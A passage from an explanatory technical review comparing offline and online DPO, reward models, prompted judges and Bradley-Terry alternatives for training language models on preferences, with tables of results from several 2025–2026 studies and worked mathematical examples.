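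Semi-online training falls between the two. The copy of the model that writes responses receives the latest weights only at intervals. The share of math problems solved was as follows.

| Training | Steps between refreshes | Math500 (%) | NuminaMath (%) | AMC23 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
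| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Refreshing every 100 steps achieved the full gain. This makes training more efficient, because a developer can generate the responses for 100 steps in parallel instead of stopping after each update. On chat, however, the same interval made training unstable. The chat training set had only 1,000 prompts, and 32 steps made a full pass over it.

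Online DPO and GRPO differ only in the optimiser, and their results on mathematics are within the margin of error. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one, and adding the GRPO loss to that version of DPO, but neither changed the results much.

The online runs also had side effects. On chat, responses grew longer during training because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. On mathematics, the policy's next-token probabilities became concentrated on fewer and fewer tokens, and responses could collapse to a very short length if the reference policy stayed fixed. The probability of the chosen response did not fall much in the mathematics runs, and adding a supervised term to keep it high did not help. Likelihood displacement, which was very damaging in some offline experiments, therefore seems not to have been a serious problem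 in these runs.

The choice of optimiser can still matter, if only because some optimisers fail. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models with shared code and data. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 31.2%. Offline DPO raised its score to 49.1%, and the best of three versions of GRPO raised it to 58.0%. Li attributes the 8.9-point difference to online training, but the optimiser changed as well. The other two versions of GRPO, which were also online, reached only 39.6% and 5.2% after their first pass over the data.

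The lead is also good evidence about only one benchmark at one model size. On MATH, a harder benchmark, the best GRPO model came fourth out of five methods, though all five were within 0.54 points of each other. Li attributes the difference between the benchmarks to GSM8K rewarding answers in the right format, which training can teach quickly. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO was slightly ahead of GRPO (34.0% to 32.5%), and there were no online runs at 3 or 7 billion.

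The same study tested 20 losses from the DPO family at 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs each. After correction for multiple comparisons, none was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO came first, with 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%.

The setting may have hurt SimPO in the smaller model. SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token, but Li used the same $\beta$ of 0.1 as for DPO, with a target of 0.5. To reach the target, that average would have to be 5 higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one, which makes its tokens about 148 times as likely on average. The weights SimPO gives to training pairs therefore hardly shrink during training. The setting can't fully explain the result, since it worked well at 7 billion parameters, but it is a reason to doubt that the ranking reflects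 the losses themselves.

### Larger models and smaller gains

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on much larger models. Apertus is a family of language models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre, which publish the training data and code along with the weights. Both the offline and online versions of their DPO training used a prompted language model for all the scoring, with no reward model fitted to preference pairs.

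For the offline data, 24 models with 0.5 to 675 billion parameters answered each of about 246,000 prompts. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the best and worst answers formed the preference pair. The gap within pairs was large, averaging 3.8 points out of a possible 4, and 97% of the rejected answers scored below 2. In online training, the current policy generated 8 or 12 responses to each prompt, and a smaller judge picked the best and worst. The table gives average benchmark scores from the trial runs. The 8B and 70B columns use different sets of benchmarks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

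| Training | 8B, development | 8B, held-out | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 51.4 | 49.3 | 54.0 |
| Offline DPO | 54.0 | 50.8 | 56.1 |
| Online DPO | 54.6 | 52.0 | 55.5 |
| Offline, then online | 55.4 | 53.5 | – |
| Both mixed in each step | 55.5 | 53.8 | 55.6 |

For the 8B model, online training was worth 0.6 points on the development benchmarks and 1.2 on the held-out ones. Even this small gain isn't all due to fresh responses. The judge, the learning rate, the value of $\beta$ and the exact form of the loss also changed. The offline version divided each log-ratio by the length of the response, which in an earlier trial had raised offline DPO's average by 1.4 points, more than the step from offline to online did here. (It used a $\beta$ of 25. For a response of 250 tokens, that equals an ordinary $\beta$ of 0.1.)

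In an earlier set of "online" runs, a programming mistake kept the new weights from reaching the copy of the model that generated responses, so all the responses came from the starting policy. The best of these runs scored 56.1, compared with 55.4 for offline DPO from the same checkpoint. That 0.7-point lead is about as large as the 0.6-point lead in the table, which comes from the later comparison, apparently run after the mistake was fixed. If so, generating new responses from the updated policy did little for the Apertus model. The gain may have come from training on its own responses instead of other models', or from the change of judge and settings. This evidence is weak because the two sets of runs started from different checkpoints.

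For the 70B model, offline DPO did better overall. Its lead comes largely from chat (39.5 against 24.2), tool use and agreement with a published charter of values. Online DPO was better at following instructions (88.5 against 84.1) and on knowledge (61.7 against 56.4). The offline policy's responses averaged 501 tokens, compared with 231 for the online policy. A language model judges the chat benchmarks, and such judges tend to favour longer answers, so length may explain part of the gap in chat. The offline policy also produced broken text, such as endless repetition, in 10.6% of cases, compared with 2.2% for the online policy.

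The online run was also poorly tuned, because it used a learning rate chosen for the 8B model. On an older 70B checkpoint, Xu, Turki and colleagues had found that the same rate shortened responses from 280 to 160 tokens and lowered the coding score from 60.5 to 44.3, while a lower rate with a larger $\beta$ avoided the damage. The final 70B recipe runs offline DPO first, to restore response length, and then online DPO at half that learning rate. The two stages together raised the average from 55.3 to 61.2.

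Online training brought little or no improvement in *CroCo* (2026), which trained EuroLLM-9B, a European multilingual model, and tested it on tasks in Danish. The same reward model scored the responses for both offline and online DPO. Offline DPO raised the average score by about 0.6 points within 200 steps and then levelled off, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. The paper attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy learns to exploit the errors of an outside reward model. That can happen, but an outside reward model also supplied the labels in the chat experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues, where online training gained 30 points. A reward model that is less reliable in Danish than in English would explain both results, though nobody has tested this.

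### What can label the new responses

Online training needs a label for every new pair. A trained reward model is one possible source, and people are the obvious alternative, since the reward model imitates their preferences. But people could not keep up with a run like the one for the 8B Apertus model, which covered 242,688 prompts with 12 responses each, or 2.9 million responses, in under 12 hours. They can label new responses only in occasional batches, as they did for Ziegler and colleagues in 2019, who used the labels to train a reward model. None of the newer comparisons had people label responses during training, so the case for human labels in online DPO is an argument by analogy.

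A prompted language model can score responses fast enough for training. In the offline stage of *Apertus 1.5*, the judge produced one token, a digit from 1 to 5, and the score was the average of the five digits weighted by their probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.2 for 3 and 0.8 for 4 give a score of 3.8. This weighting separates responses that would otherwise tie. The offline judge scored truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following separately, but the four scores were so closely correlated that the online stage used only helpfulness. The online judge, with 27 billion parameters, matched or beat the 235-billion-parameter offline judge on three public tests of judging.

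Online DPO with this judge raised the final 8B model's average from 49.3 to 54.8, so a developer can evidently do without a reward model fitted to preference pairs. But the judge's standard for a good answer comes from its own training, and the judge may be biased. It was one of the 24 models that wrote answers for the offline data, and it supplied 21.6% of the chosen ones. Xu, Turki and colleagues concede that it may have favoured its own answers.

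Where answers are right or wrong, an automatic checker needs fewer resources and is more reliable than either. Lanchantin and colleagues ran online DPO from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using labels from a checker on mathematics prompts, a reward model on chat prompts, or both. The AlpacaEval figures here come from a different judge, GPT-4o, so they can't be compared with the earlier ones.

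| Source of labels | Math500 (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Checker | 58.7 | 36.2 |
| Reward model | 35.0 | 62.8 |
| Both | 57.3 | 65.6 |

Training on each kind of label improved the policy on what that label measured, but had little effect or did harm elsewhere. With the reward model alone, the policy lost 12 points in mathematics. The prompts changed along with the labels, so the effect of a reward model on mathematics prompts remains unknown from this table. The table shows that online training doesn't need a reward model where a checker exists, and that new responses don't bring general improvement unless the labels suit the task.

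Using the policy's own implicit reward requires no separate reward model, but it is the weakest substitute for one. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, further rounds of DPO gained only about a quarter as much when the implicit reward supplied the labels as when an explicit reward model did.

A policy may be a better judge when it puts its judgement into words. The last training stage of the 8B Apertus model uses written judgements instead of preference pairs or reward scores. The policy writes a response, and a judge comments on how well it follows the charter. The policy then recalculates the probability of each token in its response with the comment added to the prompt, and training moves the probabilities it assigns without the comment towards these. When the policy wrote the comments itself, it won 73.2% of comparisons on agreement with the charter, against 67.4% with a separate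 judge, although it lost about 3% in mathematics. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that a model asked whether an answer is correct recognises paraphrases that an implicit reward gets wrong.

Offline training can even do without a judge. According to Lambert, work on "delta learning" takes the chosen response from a large model, such as Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a small model, such as Qwen3-0.6B. The label rests only on the assumption that the larger model wrote the better answer. The argument is that the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than how good either is.

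Where a benefit appeared, labels on new responses explain it better than the reward model does. In the Llama experiments on chat, offline DPO used the same reward model as online DPO and still did 30 points worse, and a similar pattern appeared on mathematics with no reward model. The size of the benefit is much less certain. It was about one point for the 8B Apertus model and zero for EuroLLM, and a badly chosen learning rate was enough to cancel it for the 70B Apertus model.

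None of these studies ran online DPO on the same prompts with a trained reward model and then with a prompted judge, keeping everything else the same. That comparison would measure how useful a trained reward model is as a labeller. A reward model might also help for a reason unrelated to new information, a possibility that Swamy and colleagues tested in a controlled experiment.

### What developers use in 2025 and 2026

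Developers who publish their recipes mostly use DPO as one stage among several. The first four entries in the table follow a list by Lambert, and the last two come from the developers' technical reports, *Thomson* (2026) and *Apertus 1.5*.

| Model | Date | Use of DPO-type losses |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | July 2025 | DPO on reasoning traces after supervised fine-tuning |
| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | November 2025 | The same, with pairs built by delta learning |
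| LFM2 (Liquid AI) | November 2025 | Length-normalised DPO on semi-online data, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards |
| Nemotron 3 (NVIDIA) | December 2025 | DPO and BCO combined in one offline stage |
| Thomson | August 2026 | Two stages of DPO, the second as preparation for reinforcement learning |
| Apertus 1.5 | October 2026 | Online DPO after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, preceded by offline DPO for the 70B model |

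Nemotron 3 is the only entry in this list with an explicit reward model. A generative reward model, which writes its judgements as text, scored the data for the offline stage, and DPO and BCO did the optimisation. Several of these recipes still use reinforcement learning, but often with a checker in place of the reward model used in RLHF.

DPO can come before or after reinforcement learning. Thomson's second DPO stage comes before it and prepares the model for long research tasks by familiarising it with search tools before it has to explore with them. The developers cut recorded research sessions at important decisions and pair a better next step with a worse one, such as calling a search tool instead of answering from memory. This training is offline because the pairs come from earlier sessions. In Apertus, DPO comes after reinforcement learning and repairs some of its effects, such as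 overly short answers.

Lambert thinks DPO can produce a good model but not the best one. In his view, it works well in recipes that draw training data from many teacher models, but most laboratories have the engineers to run methods with higher peak performance. He offers this as a hypothesis about why people so rarely mention DPO in connection with the strongest models. The comparisons above can't confirm it because none of them involved such a model.

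Some commercial developers also offer DPO as a service. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used OpenAI's DPO interface to fine-tune GPT-4.1 mini on 438 preference pairs per pass. A customer with a few hundred pairs can thus train a policy without fitting a reward model or running reinforcement learning, regardless of how OpenAI trains its own models.

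## Why a reward model can help without adding information

In most of the experiments with fresh responses, the labels came from a model trained on other data, such as an existing reward model or a prompted judge, so they can contain information that the preference pairs lack. Swamy and colleagues removed this advantage by training the reward model on the same pairs as offline DPO, and the policies trained with it were still better than those trained with offline DPO.

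### Why no new information enters

Write $T$ for the judges' true preferences, $D$ for the preference pairs, $r$ for the reward model fitted to them, and $L$ for the labels it gives to new responses. Each depends on $T$ only through the one before it. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives

$$I(T;L)\le I(T;r)\le I(T;D),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the pairs contain no evidence on whether judges like jokes in a summary, the reward model's labels on joking summaries are guesses. The starting language model may also contain relevant knowledge, but offline DPO starts from the same model.

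Sampling from the policy adds no information about the judges either, because one could in principle calculate the optimal policy from the reward model without drawing any samples.

The inequality limits what a perfect learner could extract from the data, but an actual training run may extract much less. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a sudoku, which becomes easier when someone fills in more squares, even though the original squares already determine the solution. A reward model might likewise put the same information into a form that is easier to learn from.

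### The controlled experiment

Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They first fine-tuned each model on about 117,000 example summaries. They then used about 93,000 preference pairs to train one copy with offline DPO and another as an explicit reward model.

For the online runs, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post. The reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries formed a new preference pair. The policy then trained on these pairs with the DPO loss, using the same $\beta$ and learning rate as offline DPO. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones, averaged over three training runs.

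| Training | 1.4B (%) | 2.8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO policy | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 6.4 points at the smaller model size and 5.9 at the larger when both started from the same fine-tuned model and took the same number of steps. Extra training explains little of this gap, since a second offline pass added only 2.5 points. With 600 test prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is about 2 points, so the difference between the two online runs at 2.8 billion parameters means little.

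The online runs used only the order of the reward model's scores, so the size of the differences between scores can't explain the result. But the online and offline runs differed in more than their data. The policy sampled its summaries at a temperature of 0.1, which makes likely tokens even likelier, so the online runs multiplied the next-token logits by 10 before computing the loss. With $\beta$ at 0.05, if training widens the gap between two tokens' logits by 1 at the point where the chosen and rejected summaries first differ, the margin grows by 0.05 offline and 0.5 online. Swamy and colleagues describe the scaling as standard practice, but it may account for part of the difference in results.

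"Online" also has a weaker meaning here than in the previous section. The policy wrote all its summaries before each round of training and none during it. Lanchantin and colleagues would call the first of the two online runs offline, because their offline run also used the best and worst of the starting model's responses. Their 30-point gap therefore measures the benefit of refreshing responses. The 6-point gap on summaries measures the benefit of replacing human-labelled pairs with the policy's own summaries, labelled by a reward model, so it is compatible with their result but doesn't replicate it.

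### Five rival explanations

Tang and colleagues concluded that a policy learns more from its own responses than from a fixed dataset. Swamy and colleagues reject this explanation using the argument about information, not an experiment. That argument shows that the policy's own responses contain no new evidence about the judges, but the optimiser may still make better progress by correcting text that the policy actually writes.

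A second explanation is the coverage problem that Song and colleagues identified, which lets offline DPO drift away from the reference policy. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but give four reasons why it can't be the whole explanation:

- Adding a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO narrows the gap without closing it.
- SimPO performs well without any reference policy.
- Online training also wins on some tasks where staying close to the reference policy matters little.
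- Both versions in their experiment used the same DPO loss, with the same kind of regularisation.

The last reason is weak. The DPO loss constrains the policy only on the responses used in training, so it controls the policy better when the policy itself generated those responses.

Third, online training might present an easier optimisation problem. Xu and colleagues had argued that offline methods face additional local minima, but they compared offline DPO with PPO, so the loss differed too. Swamy and colleagues tested whether redundant samples make optimisation easier even when the loss stays the same. They nearly tripled the online training data by adding the prompts from supervised fine-tuning. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger. The extra samples therefore brought almost no benefit, although the first 93,000 prompts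 may already have provided most of the benefit of redundancy.

The fourth explanation is that explicit reward models make better use of varied data. The human preference pairs contain summaries from many policies. To remove this variety, Swamy and colleagues drew two summaries of each post from the fine-tuned 1.4-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4o pick the better one. Offline DPO on these pairs reached 56.8%. Online DPO reached 58.8% when started from the fine-tuned model and 65.2% when started from the offline DPO policy. They conclude from the last figure that online DPO's advantage persists on less varied data.

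In the other online run, where both methods started from the fine-tuned model, the gap shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0, and a gap that small could be sampling error. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because that run merely relabels the same kind of summaries with a reward model instead of GPT-4o. But if learning a reward model first is valuable in itself, it should have helped here too. The run that reached 65.2% had an extra round of training on summaries written by an improved policy, and these fresh responses may explain much of its lead.

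The last rival explanation is that explicit reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. The explicit model ranked and selected summaries better than either kind of implicit reward. At 1.4 billion parameters, its likelihood score on held-out pairs was 0.593, compared with 0.567 for a reward equal to the policy's log-probability and 0.526 for DPO's reward. Swamy and colleagues list this explanation in the main text among those their experiments rule out, but say in the appendix that they did not falsify it. They object that it leaves the cause unexplained, since the explicit model already does better on familiar data.

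### A simple judge and a complicated writer

The explanation they prefer starts from a generation-verification gap, meaning that judging an answer is easier than producing one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that researchers use the term for several different phenomena. One is factual: it is easier to recognise a name in a list than to recall it. Another is computational: for some problems, checking a proposed solution takes little work, while every known way of finding one can take an enormous amount. (That this must be so is a widely held conjecture, which nobody has proved.)

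Swamy and colleagues are mainly concerned with how much data learning takes. Like Shi and colleagues, they argue that a reward model only scores finished responses, while a policy has to choose each token based on what may follow. DPO therefore has to learn the more complicated function even if the underlying reward is simple.

This alone does not explain why the reward model needs fewer labels. Classical arguments for learning a reward before a policy assume that there are fewer possible reward functions than policies. In this experiment, the two networks are almost identical, so neither has a smaller set of functions to search. The hypothesis therefore needs a second premise, that large neural networks trained by gradient descent learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. If the judges' reward is simple, reward-model training tends to find a simple reward. The second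 stage then finds a policy that is optimal for that reward, which excludes policies that are optimal only for complicated rewards.

Suppose a post has four possible summaries, each either long or short and either with or without the main point. A judge has compared only the two long ones and chosen the one with the main point. The reward model can score a summary only by whether it states the main point or only by its length. The table shows two policies. The first is optimal for the resulting reward, with an entropy bonus and $\beta = 1$. The second is fitted directly, with a separate logit for each summary.

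| Summary | Simple reward | Optimal policy for that reward | Directly fitted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with main point (chosen) | 1 | 0.366 | 0.387 |
| Long, without main point (rejected) | 0 | 0.134 | 0.143 |
| Short, with main point | 1 | 0.366 | 0.235 |
| Short, without main point | 0 | 0.134 | 0.235 |

Both policies have a margin of 1 on the labelled pair, so they fit it equally well, but only the first has also learned to prefer the main point in short summaries. A real policy shares its weights across responses, so it would also generalise to some extent, but the hypothesis is that it needs more labels to do so.

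Swamy and colleagues prove a theorem about this narrower search. Let $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$ be a set of simple reward functions and $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})$ the set of policies that are optimal for them. If the policy network can represent all those policies, the two-stage method returns the member of $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})$ that fits the labels best. This follows because a reward and its optimal policy predict the same preferences, as in the derivation of DPO. The theorem assumes that the reward model comes from the simple set, and whether ordinary training produces such a model is an empirical question.

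To support the claim that judging summaries is simple, they varied the size of the reward model in best-of-N selection. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model selected summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy about as well as a reward model of the policy's own size. Enlarging the reward model for a small policy didn't help either. These results fit the hypothesis, but noisy or scarce labels could also explain them. If the labels limit all the reward models equally, a larger one will gain nothing, however complicated the true reward is.

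An advantage that comes from needing fewer labels should also shrink as labels accumulate. The first version of the paper, from 2025, tested this by training on different fractions of the preference data and found a gap of roughly 10 to 12 points at every fraction. Its explanation was that summarisation would need far more labels than the dataset contains before the gap began to close. That is possible, but we would also expect a constant gap if the number of labels had nothing to do with the advantage. The version submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference omits this test and reports a gap of about 6 points for the same comparison.

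### Two tasks where the advantage should disappear

If the hypothesis is right, online training should not help on tasks where judging is as complicated as writing. Swamy and colleagues built two such tasks for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, one by simplifying the policy and the other by complicating the reward.

The first task was to summarise a post in two words, which hardly requires the policy to plan ahead. With a single token, the optimal policy can be computed from the rewards with a softmax, so the policy is no harder to learn than the rewards. GPT-4o wrote the training pairs, labelled them, supplied the reference summaries and judged the results. Offline DPO raised the win rate from 6.3% to 21.9%, and a round of online DPO then raised it to 23.2%. The online round added 1.3 points here, compared with 9.6 on ordinary summaries.

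For the second task, they replaced the judges with ROUGE-L, a metric that counts the words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. If the reference is "my landlord kept the deposit", the summary "the landlord kept my deposit" shares three of its five words in order and scores 0.6, while "he won't return what I paid upfront" scores 0. A reward model isn't given the reference, so to predict this score exactly it would have to encode the reference text for every post. A policy that encoded the same text could output it directly. Offline DPO scored 0.354, and a round of online DPO left the score roughly unchanged at 0.352. A second offline pass raised it to 0.358, so some improvement was still possible.

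Both results match the prediction, but how much they support the hypothesis depends on what its rivals predicted. The coverage explanation also predicts a smaller gap on the first task, because a dataset can more easily cover what the policy might write when summaries are very short. Suppose someone initially considers the two explanations equally likely, and expects a small gap with probability 0.9 under the hypothesis and 0.6 under the coverage explanation. The result raises the odds in favour of the hypothesis only from 1 to 1.5. If the probability under the coverage explanation had been 0.1, the odds would have risen to 9.

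Online DPO added 8.4 points when GPT-4o supplied the original labels and nothing when ROUGE-L did. In both experiments, the offline pairs consisted of the fine-tuned model's own summaries, and online DPO continued from the offline policy. Fresh samples alone therefore don't guarantee a gain, because the reward model also has to learn something useful from the labels.

The result could still have a simpler explanation, which is that a reward model that can't predict ROUGE-L gives labels too poor to help any policy. The reward model's accuracy on held-out ROUGE-L pairs would show how much of the result this explains. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found the least evidence against their hypothesis, and say that the other factors are hard to exclude conclusively. The hypothesis is more credible because it passed two tests it could have failed, but passing them doesn't establish that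 reward models help because they are simple.

### Ranking answers without being able to write them

Razin and colleagues challenge a related argument, that implicit rewards rank responses poorly because a policy has to learn to write good answers in order to recognise them. They consider tasks in which every response is either correct or incorrect. A reward model is a verifier with margin $\delta$ if it scores every correct response at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. Their Theorem 1 states that a policy's implicit reward can meet this condition even if, for every prompt,

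$$\pi(\text{correct}\mid x)\le e^{\delta/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct}\mid x).$$

If we multiply the reference probability of each correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1, the implicit reward of every correct response is exactly $\delta$ higher than that of every incorrect one. Rescaling can only lower the probabilities, so correct responses together become at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as likely as before, and they can remain rare if they were extremely rare to begin with.

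A corollary applies this to prompts of growing length. Razin and colleagues call a policy an efficient generator if its chance of writing a correct response falls no faster than polynomially as prompts get longer, so a manageable number of samples will usually include a correct one. If the reference policy is not an efficient generator, a policy can be a perfect verifier and still not be an efficient generator.

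Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route only requires looking up whether each step follows an edge, but no known method finds such routes quickly in every large graph. Each prompt described a graph that contained a Hamiltonian cycle, and both responses listed the graph's vertices in some order, but only the chosen response formed such a cycle. They trained Pythia-1B on these pairs both as an explicit and as an implicit reward model.

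The implicit and explicit rewards both ranked all the training pairs correctly. On new graphs, the implicit reward had an accuracy of 0.993 and the explicit model 0.980. Yet the policy behind the implicit reward didn't generate a single correct cycle, even for the training graphs. This gap between ranking and generation matters more than the small difference in accuracy.

The task also avoids the main weakness that Razin and colleagues find in implicit rewards, which is that they rely on particular tokens. The chosen and rejected responses contain the same vertices, so different wording can't make a new correct answer unfamiliar.

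### Whether the two accounts conflict

Theorem 1 concerns how well a policy ranks responses, while the main result of Swamy and colleagues concerns how well a policy writes. Take a graph of ten vertices with exactly one Hamiltonian cycle. There are 3,628,800 ways to list the vertices, and 20 of them describe the cycle, because it can start at any vertex and run in either direction. Let the reference policy write every order equally often. Applying the construction above with $\delta$ at 1 gives these probabilities:

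| $\beta$ | Factor $e^{\delta/\beta}$ | Ranking accuracy | Chance of writing the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 100% | 0.0015% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 100% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 100% | 99.96% |

All three policies rank perfectly, but only the last reliably writes correct responses. In any construction, if every correct response has an implicit reward at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one, the odds of writing a correct response must be at least $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times their reference value. With $\beta$ at 0.05, a policy that keeps a margin of 1 over all incorrect responses must write the cycle almost every time. A policy with much smaller margins can rank perfectly without writing the cycle reliably.

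A model can thus learn to rank responses without learning to write them. But if $\beta$ is small, it may not be able to learn the full strength of the judges' preferences over all responses without also learning to write. Preference pairs include only a few of those responses, and large margins on the pairs do not determine the probabilities of the rest.

The two papers do disagree about why implicit rewards rank held-out pairs less accurately. Swamy and colleagues say this happens because the policy has to learn something as complicated as a generator to fit the training pairs. The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment is strong evidence against that as a general rule, since the implicit reward fitted its pairs and generalised without learning to generate. But the experiment covers one synthetic task with exact labels, and a policy learning from noisy judgements of summaries may face other difficulties.

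Razin and colleagues did not compare policies trained with and without a reward model, so their results don't show whether the two-stage method benefits from a narrower search. Their account suggests that the method could also succeed because explicit reward models may depend less on exact wording. They would then label new summaries more accurately, and better labels would produce a better policy. This explanation would also fit the two tasks where the advantage disappeared. Two-word summaries leave less room for unfamiliar wording, and ROUGE-L rewards exact words, so recognising the same meaning in different words doesn't help.

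Work published in 2026 has not settled the matter. Swamy and colleagues' ICLR 2026 paper keeps the same preferred explanation in its abstract, and the submitted version does not address the Hamiltonian-cycle result. No independent group seems to have repeated their controlled experiment. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld et al. (2026) propose a different way in which online training narrows the search. They argue that, among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning on the policy's own responses favours those closest to the original model in KL divergence, whereas supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far away. They study how much a model forgets during training, so the result doesn't explain the gap in win rates, but it does show that sampling could restrict the search even without a simple reward model.

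A task like finding Hamiltonian cycles could help separate the two explanations for why explicit reward models help, because its responses all use the same tokens. If reward models help mainly by handling new wording, online training with one should have little advantage over offline DPO on such a task. If they help because judging a response is simpler than writing one, the advantage should be large. The graphs would have to be small enough for the policy to find a cycle occasionally, since a reward model can't pick a correct answer from 25 wrong ones.

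## Whether reward models need the Bradley-Terry model

Developers usually fit explicit reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss, which Lambert calls the canonical choice. This loss assumes that each response has a true reward and that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference in their rewards. A developer could keep the first assumption, drop the second and learn the reward in another way.

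### Responses that compete only once

The Bradley-Terry model suits contests in which each player has many matches. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives the example of Chatbot Arena, where 130 language models had taken part in 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 each. Estimating the strengths of $N$ players from random pairings takes on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons or more. In a preference dataset, the players are responses, and most are compared only once. If 100,000 responses are each compared once, the dataset has only 50,000 comparisons, while $N\log N$ is about 1.2 million.

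One match is far too little to estimate a team's strength separately. Reward models instead compute a response's strength from its features, as a sports analyst might rate a new team by its players and budget. Each comparison then also affects the scores of similar responses, including ones that nobody has compared.

Sun and colleagues prove that this works in the limit. They assume that the true reward is a smooth function of a fixed embedding (a list of $d$ numbers that represents the prompt and response), that very one-sided comparisons are rare, and that training comes close to the best fit. As the number of labels $n$ grows, the estimated reward then converges to the true one up to an additive constant. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error bound on the preference probabilities shrinks as

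$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)s}{(1+\alpha)s+d}},$$

where $s$ measures how smooth the reward is and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, how rare one-sided comparisons are. If $s$ is 2, $\alpha$ is 1 and the embedding has 2,000 dimensions, the exponent is about −0.002, and halving the bound takes around $10^{151}$ times as many labels. The theorem therefore can't explain why reward models work with tens of thousands of labels. Perhaps real rewards depend on far fewer dimensions than the embedding has.

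The analysis also favours comparisons between responses of similar quality. Mistaking a preference probability of 0.50 for 0.51 changes the estimated reward difference by 0.04, but mistaking 0.98 for 0.99 changes it by 0.70.

### Order consistency and an ordinary classifier

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need to predict preference probabilities accurately, because its purpose is to identify the better response. They propose order consistency as the goal. For any two responses with different true rewards, the learned reward $\hat r$ should satisfy

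$$\big(\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)\big)\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)>0.$$

Every strictly increasing function of the true reward meets this condition. The assumption about annotators is weaker too, since they only have to pick the better response at least half the time, and more reliably when the difference is larger. Bradley-Terry satisfies this assumption, and so does Thurstone's 1927 model, which assumes Gaussian rather than logistic noise in the judgements.

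According to one proposition, a reward model that disagrees with a share $\delta\epsilon$ of the labels orders at least $1-4\epsilon-\delta-\kappa$ of the pairs correctly, where $\kappa$ is the share of pairs on which annotators are unreliable. But $4\epsilon+\delta$ is never less than $4\sqrt{\delta\epsilon}$, so the bound drops to zero once the model disagrees with one label in 16. Even a perfect reward model disagrees with every wrong label, so the proposition guarantees nothing when more than about 6% of labels are wrong.

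As an alternative to Bradley-Terry, Sun and colleagues split each preference pair into two training examples, one labelled "won" and the other "lost". Any off-the-shelf binary classifier can learn from these, and its logit serves as the reward. The classifier estimates a response's chance of beating a random opponent. Suppose a third of responses have a reward of 0, a third have 1 and a third have 4, and that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model:

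| True reward | Chance of beating a random opponent | Classifier's logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | −1.03 |
| 1 | 0.43 | −0.30 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 1.46 |

The order is right, but the gaps of 1 and 3 have shrunk to 0.74 and 1.76.

Sun and colleagues prove that the logit is never lower than the true reward minus a constant. *ThoughtProbe* (2025), which uses a classifier's logits to guide a language model's search through possible lines of reasoning, states as a corollary of the same inequality that the logits rank responses in the same order as their true rewards. This doesn't follow, because a lower bound on each logit doesn't determine their order. The claim is still true when all responses face the same mix of opponents, since a higher reward improves a response's odds of beating each opponent.

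If the opponents differ, the classifier can rank responses in the wrong order. A response with reward 1 that always meets an opponent with reward 0 wins 73% of the time, while a response with reward 2 that always meets one with reward 3 wins only 27%. The classifier would rank the first response higher. Bradley-Terry avoids this mistake because it accounts for the opponent's score.

### More than 12,000 runs

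To compare the two approaches, Sun and colleagues used six base models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without supervised fine-tuning) to generate responses to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. Existing reward models supplied the true rewards. Simulated annotators chose the better response with probability $\sigma(k\,|\Delta r|)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in true reward. Across the six values of $k$ tested, between 5% and 38% of labels were wrong.

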